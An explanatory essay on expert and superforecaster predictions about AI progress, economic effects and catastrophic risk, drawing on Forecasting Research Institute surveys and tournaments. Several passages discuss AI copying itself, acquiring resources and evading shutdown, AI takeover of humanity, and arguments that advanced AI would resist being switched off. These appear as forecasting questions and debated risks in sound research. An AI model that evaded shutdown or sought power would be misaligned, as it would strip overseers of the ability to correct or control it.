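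The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the tenth wave, in June and July, used the same approach for benefits. The table combines the median expert's forecasts from the two waves.

| Outcome | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
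| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The median expert expected rapid AI progress to bring both more danger and longer lives, and to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% in recent decades. But forecasters expected people's average rating of their own lives worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI improves. Some thought the new wealth wouldn't be widely shared.

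These conditional forecasts also show how people can get different labels while agreeing about the danger. Suppose, leaving aside moderate progress, that two experts both put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, which makes the overall risk 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). The other thinks there is an 80% chance, which makes it 8.4%. The second expert sounds more than twice as pessimistic only because they think AI's abilities are more likely to advance rapidly.

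In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold. Some thought smaller disasters would first frighten governments into imposing protective rules, a prediction about how society would respond. The threshold could also make some worried people look unconcerned, because it excludes futures where AI permanently takes control but leaves most people alive.

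### Signs of a fast takeoff

In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about signs that AI is starting to speed up AI research. One was the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. As a reader pointed out under the post, that meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so each additional problem adds almost seven points.

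Other questions in that wave were about company valuations, hiring and data centers. The answers are at best indirect evidence about takeoff speed, partly because people can agree on a number for opposite reasons. The median expert expected top AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million. Some forecasters attributed high valuations to a bubble, doubting that the technology is worth what investors are paying. Others thought that AI agents would replace a great deal of labor, letting companies earn far more without hiring.

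The explanations from the first wave show the disagreement about takeoff more directly. Many experts who thought rapid progress was likely mentioned a feedback loop in which AI improves itself. Those who expected slow progress often pointed to physical limits, especially energy supply, or argued that AI would first need a new underlying design. One expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

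### What panelists will say and what will happen

Both remarks came from a question that the institute later had to explain more carefully. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists will choose each one at the end of that year as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues described as a 23% chance that the world will most closely resemble that scenario.

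The share of panelists an expert expects to call progress rapid can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The expert should answer 25%, despite thinking the chance of rapid progress is zero. The numbers would match only if panelists could be relied on to agree about what had happened, and they already disagree about progress so far.

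A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post announcing the panel, noted that the institute had revised both the report and the post in response, and credited a writer called titotal with a full analysis of the error. The correction matters for the labels because Murphy and colleagues used the 23% figure to contrast ordinary experts with the heads of AI companies, who predict human-level or superhuman AI within a few years. Other forecasts also support the contrast. Experts expected a small rise in white-collar jobs by 2030, while Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots will have replaced all jobs by then.

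The institute gives prizes for accuracy, so every question needs an answer that somebody can look up. No official statistic records whether AI progress has been "rapid", so the institute asked about the panel's future opinion instead. The AGI question is similar but less confusing, since it asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The answer still depends on the panel's standards. If panelists expect more of AI every year, most of them might not agree that AGI exists until well after a system first meets the definition.

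Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes another complaint about the institute's summaries. It objects that a blog post about the fifth wave left out some of the full report's nuance about when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters and has an obvious interest in the answer.

### Who was wrong, and in which direction

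Some of the panel's forecasts can already be compared with results. FrontierMath is a set of problems that can take an expert mathematician hours or days. In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 75% of them by the end of 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, so AI passed the central forecast of about three-quarters of them more than four years early.

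AI also made progress on mathematicians' hardest problems sooner than expected. The median expert gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of that kind was about 2054.

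Some panelists gave low forecasts for reasons other than doubt about AI. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and many LEAP panelists cited this as a reason that a date of 2027 or 2030 was nearly impossible. One expert thought there was a 40% chance that nobody could solve any of the problems. An analyst who sorted people by their forecasts would have called these panelists capability skeptics without knowing what they thought AI could do.

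Todd, who writes about AI and is also a LEAP panelist, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and not by much. As a rule of thumb, Todd says that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Forecasts made about a year ahead have sometimes been very accurate. AI Digest asked people to predict AI benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. But here too the largest misses were underestimates. The median was too low by 12.6 points on a test of simple computer tasks and by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

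The labels would have been little help in predicting the direction of these errors, since almost everyone erred the same way. They are more useful for predicting the size of the errors, provided that "skeptic" means capability skeptic. Todd gives the example of Eric Schmidt's July 2025 prediction about progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing claims about AI, dismissed as "pure fantasy".

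The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" don't separate accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. Besides company leaders, Todd gives high marks to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI quickly becomes superhuman. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known of the people the press calls doomers. Events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Company leaders and doomers disagree about whether AI will turn out well, but both groups expected it to improve quickly and were closer to the truth about that than the people in between.

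"Company leaders" is also a loose category. Murphy and colleagues quote Musk as saying in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI might arrive in five to ten years. Someone who took both forecasts literally could have been wrong by anywhere from a few months to a decade.

Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. A person who doubted in early 2025 that AI would soon solve famous problems was badly wrong, but one who doubted that it would soon transform the economy has been right so far. An article that called both people "skeptics" would have hidden what each one doubted.

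Todd's scoring is limited because it relies heavily on benchmarks and revenue, and because Todd, who had predicted faster progress than most, chose what to include. But Todd also reports clear personal misses, including a forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. The scoring is also incomplete, since many of the panel's forecasts, such as those about self-driving cars, drugs and AI companions, won't have answers until 2027 or later.

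A good forecasting record on one subject may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who predicted AI's abilities well have done much worse on politics and culture. The technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Superforecasters earned their title largely on geopolitical questions but have underestimated AI more than once, including in a 2022 tournament.

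The forecasts of harm will take longer to score. In the ninth wave, the median expert thought that if a major harm event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Combined with the 62% chance of such an event by 2050, that implies a chance of about 16% by 2031. Five years without one would therefore match the median expert's expectations and do little to show whether the pessimists were wrong.

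## Do economists disagree about AI's abilities or its effects?

Two people may disagree about future economic growth because they expect different AI capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to affect the economy differently. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham concluded from the range of growth forecasts, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) quote that sentence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* but reach the opposite conclusion.

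If Cunningham is right, economists who expect ordinary growth are usually capability skeptics. Karger and colleagues' view would mean that many of these economists expect very capable AI and doubt only that it will transform the economy.

### The forecasts behind Cunningham's claim

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of what AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest is by MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that 23% of those will be worth automating within ten years. Automating those tasks, 4.6% of the total, would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade. Korinek and Suh assumed that AI will be able to do all work within 20 years, and their model produced growth of about 18% a year.

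Acemoglu's 23% reflects costs, not what AI can do. But even if businesses automated every exposed task, his estimate would rise only to about 3% over the decade (0.71 ÷ 0.23), so most of the gap between the two results must come from assumptions about AI itself. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the range of forecasts to three questions, and the first is which jobs AI can automate.

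This supports Cunningham, but a model's output isn't always its author's forecast. The 30-point estimate comes from a model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, said he didn't personally predict such growth over the next ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18% is for one of several scenarios. Finding out what economists themselves disagree about required asking them about the same AI.

### Forecasts with and without a scenario

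Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest studied AI policy, mostly at think tanks. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region barely changed the results.

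Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for 2030, much like those LEAP used:

- **Slow:** AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can handle almost all of the programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can shrink years of research into months or days.

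The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people can, whether or not anybody uses it. Diffusion therefore counts as part of AI's effects, as Cunningham also classified it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. But they disagreed. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

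The participants then forecast the economy, first without a scenario and then under each one. Without a scenario, the median economist expected the economy to grow 2.5% a year in the five years to 2030, about the same as in recent years. The median forecast was 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. For 2050, the median forecast for labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 58.3% without a scenario and 55% under rapid progress. The actual rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

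The average economist thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not, but the median economist still expected ordinary growth. Their written reasons included the decades that businesses took to benefit from electricity and computers, an aging population, and shortages of energy and chips. Most of these economists weren't skeptical about AI's capabilities, though a reporter might call them AI skeptics.

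### Splitting the variance twice

LEAP's researchers divided the variance of a panel's forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and the disagreement between people. Karger and colleagues first divide it by scenario:

total variance = variance within scenarios + variance between scenarios.

They then divide each of those by forecaster, which gives four parts:

- *uncertainty about outcomes*: how unsure each economist is about growth even when told the scenario;
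- *disagreement about outcomes*: how far economists' expected growth differs under the same scenario;
- *uncertainty about the scenario*: how unsure each economist is about which scenario will occur;
- *disagreement about the scenario*: how far economists differ in the probabilities they give.

Participants gave a full range of outcomes only when assuming the rapid scenario and when assuming no particular scenario. Karger and colleagues used these answers to calculate what each participant must expect if progress isn't rapid, so the calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios.

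An invented example in the paper's appendix shows that the method can produce results that support Cunningham. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Disagreement about the scenario makes up 11% of the total variance and disagreement about outcomes only 3%, so A and B disagree mainly about AI progress.

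The real forecasts showed the opposite. The table gives each part's share of the total variance for growth in the five years to 2030 and labor force participation in 2050.

| | Growth, economists | Growth, AI experts | Participation, economists | Participation, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about outcomes | 78.7% | 79.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about outcomes | 16.1% | 14.3% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
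| Uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Disagreement about AI's abilities and disagreement about outcomes together make up 16.4% of the variance in economists' growth forecasts. Disagreement about outcomes accounts for 98% of that share, and for 97% of the equivalent share among AI experts. For participation forecasts, it accounts for about 99% in both groups, although the AI experts disagreed with one another much more than the economists did.

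Most of the variance in the growth forecasts isn't disagreement at all. About 84% of it is economists' own uncertainty.

Nearly all of the 5.2% of variance that lies between scenarios is each economist's own uncertainty, and only the 0.3% reflects disagreement between economists. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a Twitter thread about the study that attributes the whole 5.2% to "disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". The fair comparison is between the 0.3% and the 16.1%, not between the 5.2% and the other 95%.

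### Why the scenario counts for so little

The smallest part of the variance follows a simple formula:

disagreement about the scenario = (gap in expected growth between scenarios)² × variance of the economists' probabilities.

The published shares imply that economists expect growth to be about one percentage point higher if AI progress is rapid, and that the probabilities they assign to rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 0.08. Differences in those probabilities therefore contribute about 1² × 0.08² = 0.0064 to a total variance of about 2.2, or 0.3%.

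The result is therefore small partly because of how it is calculated. If every economist thought that AI's abilities made no difference to growth, the part due to disagreement about the scenario would be zero, even if half of them were certain of rapid progress and the other half certain of slow progress. The one-point gap would have to be about seven times as large, if nothing else changed, for disagreement about the scenario to match disagreement about outcomes.

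I don't think this makes the finding empty, because nothing forced economists to expect such a small gap.

Economists could have forecast an enormous effect, as Korinek and Suh's model does. Two other results suggest that economists' views on AI's abilities have little to do with their growth forecasts. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected only slightly more growth than the rest. And when LEAP asked its own panel similar questions in February 2026, the median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance instead of 10%, but made the same growth forecast of 2.5%.

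### How far the result counts against Cunningham

Economists can disagree about outcomes for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose one expects 2% growth in every scenario and another expects 3%, because they disagree about immigration. They agree that AI will make no difference, but the calculation counts the whole gap between them as disagreement about outcomes. The middle half of economists' growth forecasts spanned 0.7 percentage points under slow AI progress, so some of their disagreement would evidently exist even without much AI progress. The range was roughly twice as wide, at 1.6 points, under rapid progress.

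Karger and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which is that each scenario combines research, programming, robotics and more, so two people may imagine different systems when they read "rapid". One may also expect AI to barely reach the rapid scenario while the other expects it to go far beyond. Both differences are about AI's abilities, but the calculation would count them as differences about its effects. Karger and colleagues think this matters little because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

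That reply works better for 2030 than for 2050, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two AI experts could agree on the moderate scenario and still disagree about whether AI will be able to do every job by 2040. Their forecasts of participation in 2050 would then differ widely because they disagree about AI, but the table would show this as disagreement about outcomes. This may partly explain the AI experts' 61.7%, and it makes the growth forecasts for 2030 a better test.

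The study also included few people with the most extreme expectations, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, and its methods reduced the influence of some of the extreme forecasts it did collect. They capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts, although a quarter of the AI experts expected at least that much in the late 2040s if progress is rapid. They also dropped answers that implied an impossible (negative) variance for the slower scenarios, which removed up to about a fifth of economists' answers on some questions. People who think rapid progress is likely and would change the economy a great deal are more likely to give such answers.

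Even so, the comparison between groups doesn't support Cunningham. AI experts and economists gave moderate or rapid progress almost the same combined probability, 62% and 61%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. But if progress is rapid, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% a year in the late 2040s, while the median economist expected 3.5%. According to the summary, participants with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 also often expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that outweigh every obstacle. An outside commentator, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor, likewise thought their disagreement with the median participant about 2030 was probably mostly about how fast AI spreads.

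In a later draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) says that if computers could do everything people can do, "things would go bananas". The median economist in the survey did not expect anything like that from AI that surpasses people at most tasks. The remaining tasks might explain the difference, because they could hold back the whole economy. If they don't, Cunningham and the median economist disagree about the economics.

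Cunningham's explanation still fits the published models, whose assumptions about AI's abilities differ enormously, while Karger and colleagues' explanation fits the economists they surveyed, at least for growth up to 2030. Neither explanation shows what divides those economists from people who expect growth of 30% a year, because hardly anyone in the survey expected growth that fast.

### From economists to AI researchers

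The AI experts' results don't necessarily represent the views of AI researchers. About half of the group worked on policy, and the survey measured disagreement about American economic statistics. It had no questions about how hard alignment is or how likely a catastrophe is, and people who agree about GDP can disagree about both.

The formula also applies to P(doom). Someone who accepted LEAP's median forecasts of catastrophe (2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid) and switched from certainty about slow progress to certainty about rapid progress would raise their estimate by only 8 percentage points. Published estimates differ by far more than that. A researcher at 60% and one at 1% must therefore disagree about how dangerous AI would be at a given level of ability, or about what happens after 2030.

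That second possibility is a reason not to reuse the three scenarios unchanged. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff think AI's abilities could change enormously within a year or two of the rapid scenario, and a survey that stops there would record their disagreement with everyone else as one about effects. A version for AI researchers would need scenarios for later years and at least one for systems far beyond human ability.

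## Structured exchanges between concerned and skeptical forecasters

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 60% and someone who puts it at 1% may never have had to answer each other's best arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has twice brought such people together to forecast and argue, in a large tournament in 2022 and a small, intensive study in 2023. The skeptics in the 2023 study were risk skeptics, and few were also capability skeptics.

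### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts on 172 questions about threats to humanity and had incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive arguments.

The AI experts were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the report on the follow-up study. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but by a smaller margin. Views varied within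 both groups, and at least two of the domain experts, whom the institute later recruited as skeptics, put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%.

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold, but their forecasts of near-term AI progress were closer. The median expert expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

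Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were. The difference between short-term and long-term forecasts also has a more charitable explanation, since anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it far surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

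#### Who forecast better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The comparison covered three tests of language models and the mathematics olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, experts had given these results a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. For the olympiad alone, experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. The four results are weaker evidence for the experts than four independent successes would be, because the rapid improvement of language models probably explains all of them.

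On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters because they were more optimistic. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends.

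The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions resolved so far and their views on long-term risks, so accuracy about 2024 doesn't show whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The check was limited because few of the 38 questions were about AI, and someone who understands AI may know little about other subjects, such as hydrogen. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

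### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers had a simpler explanation for why participants in the tournament didn't persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them hadn't really encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a few months wasn't enough to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant, Damien Laird, recalled that team discussions had dwindled.

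In April and May 2023, before Alexander's post appeared, the institute gave the arguments much more time in an *adversarial collaboration*. In this format, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected their estimates to be above 10%. It found these participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

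The skeptics read background material on the case for AI risk. Both groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI will cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or a collapse that keeps the human population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Like LEAP's definition of a catastrophe, theirs excludes futures in which AI permanently takes control but most people survive.

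| | Median at start | Range at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The skeptics' arguments explain little of the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates, three of them because, they said, governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that doesn't meet that definition, and the sixth gave no reason.

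The two groups' ranges didn't overlap at the start or at the end, mostly because the institute had chosen people with opposing views. How united each group looks depends on the scale. In percentage points, the skeptics nearly agreed by the end, while the concerned participants were spread over more than 50 points. But the skeptics' highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, compared with only 23 times for the concerned group. The concerned group's median was about 170 times the skeptics' median.

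Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between the two groups. In a survey at the end, members of each group listed the other side's best arguments, and their lists largely matched the arguments that side gave. However, the study's researchers judged the match themselves, and some participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them.

### How much is a crux worth?

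Participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on 33 of them, each made in ten minutes or less. It also asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Nearly all the questions were about events by 2030. Participants estimated the chance of each event and the risk of catastrophe if it happened. The institute then calculated the risk their answers implied if it didn't.

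To be valuable, a crux needs a reasonable chance of going either way, and the answer has to make a difference. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Those figures have to average out to her current estimate:

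0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

If they averaged 25%, Alice would already have reason to be more worried than she is.

The value of the crux is the share of Alice's uncertainty that she can expect the answer to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty about an event with probability *p* is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and highest when *p* is one half. With base-10 logarithms, Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 at an estimate of 28% and 0.1888 at 15.7%, so she can expect it to be 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888 = 0.2128 once she knows the answer. That is a fall of 2.1%. A crystal ball that showed whether the catastrophe will happen would remove 100%.

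A value of 2.1% would have put the question among the concerned group's best. Their most valuable question about events by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers will say that their estimates of the risk have halved, which was worth 2.4% to the median member. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament will put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, which was worth 1.15%. Each group would therefore learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply defer to their peers.

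Finding out whether alignment researchers had changed their minds would not change the median skeptic's view. It would probably widen the gap between the groups, because the concerned participants thought a change of mind was unlikely. If it didn't happen, they would become more worried, while most skeptics would not change their views.

The median member of each group expected to learn nothing about the risk of extinction from the answers to six of the questions. One was whether the American economy will grow by an average of at least 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the government will require testing of AI systems before release. People who follow the debate often discuss such events.

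### Why one of the best cruxes closes about 5% of the gap

For each pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much the answer to a question could be expected to narrow the pair's disagreement. The best question overall was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting both its quick and in-depth versions, this question was the best one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

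The table shows the forecasts of a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into a probability of 22.2%, using the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than the current gap. Their own measure of disagreement is logarithmic and gives an expected reduction of 5.35%.

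Blake's estimate hardly changes whether or not the abilities are found, so the gap can narrow only if Yael becomes less worried. Finding the abilities would widen it. If the chance of the discovery is 31.5%, Yael's two possible estimates average out to the current one, so the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points if Blake accepted that probability. The expected gap falls by one point only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that the discovery is less likely.

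Resolving a crux can close most of the gap between two forecasters if they disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. In another of the report's examples, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so seeing whether it happens would settle most of their disagreement. Blake and Yael, by contrast, disagree mainly about what the evidence would mean, much as economists in the institute's later survey disagreed more about AI's effects than about its abilities.

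The METR question was more useful for other pairs. Riley, a concerned forecaster, gave the discovery a 55% chance, and Flint, a skeptic, gave it 1%. Learning the answer could be expected to close 23% of their disagreement.

These figures are for one question at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how people would react to several surprises together, which might move them much further. The best crux may also be one that nobody thought of. People could also disagree about whether the METR event had happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether keeping copies of itself with several cloud providers would be enough for a model to "evade shutdown", or whether it would have to break into secure computing clusters, which is much harder. A skeptic who imagines the easy version and a concerned participant who imagines the hard one will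 appear to disagree about the same evidence.

### Agreement about powerful AI

The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The study defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Most of the participants labeled skeptics were therefore not skeptical about how capable AI would become.

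They also partly agreed about how badly things could eventually go. The table gives the median chance of a severely bad outcome from AI, meaning human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
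| No such outcome by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over a thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a severely bad outcome and the skeptics gave 30%. (The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40% rather than 30% because medians of separate answers don't have to be consistent.) The concerned participants put nearly all of the danger in this century, while the skeptics put most of theirs after it. An interviewer who asked only about the risk by 2100 would therefore find two camps, but might not notice them by asking only about the next thousand years.

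The skeptics gave a 4% chance that people's misuse of AI will cause the large fall in well-being by 2100, slightly higher than the concerned group's 2%.

Some of the skeptics disliked the implication that they weren't concerned. Blake put the term "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because it seemed to apply to Blake too. Another skeptic, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". One skeptic thought that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. The label "skeptic" here means that someone gave a low probability, and that person may still want something done.

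### Where the groups parted

#### When AI takes over as the main force in the world

Participants gave the year in which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the primary force determining the future and had at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

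The skeptics gave several reasons why powerful AI might exist for centuries without taking charge. A small share of important tasks may continue to need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robotics may advance more slowly than software. AI may remain more like a tool than an agent, and societies may decide not to use it widely. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI will be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Some skeptics thought that AI capable of causing extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs. Their doubts about AI's abilities were mostly about robotics and intelligence far beyond the human level.

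The skeptics' doubts about diffusion strongly affected their economic forecasts. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The lowest concerned forecast (15%) was above the highest skeptical one (11.2%). Ten participants thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups included people who thought it would raise the risk and people who thought it would lower it. Some took explosive growth as evidence that people can control powerful AI, and others took it as evidence that AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous.

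The year of displacement is harder to interpret. As the LessWrong reader pointed out, it isn't clear whether the question covers people who defer to trustworthy AI advisers, or people who gradually enhance themselves until they become artificial minds. Some participants didn't consider displacement a bad outcome.

#### How often dangerous goals arise

The concerned participants appealed to instrumental convergence, expecting an advanced AI to seek resources and resist being switched off whatever its final goal was. They also argued that an AI that had learned a safe goal in training might pursue a different one in unfamiliar situations. The skeptics accepted that dangerous goals were possible but saw no reason to think them common, arguing that few of the enormous number of possible goals require getting rid of humanity. They added that deception and violence have downsides, and that a system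 trained on human writing may well pick up human values.

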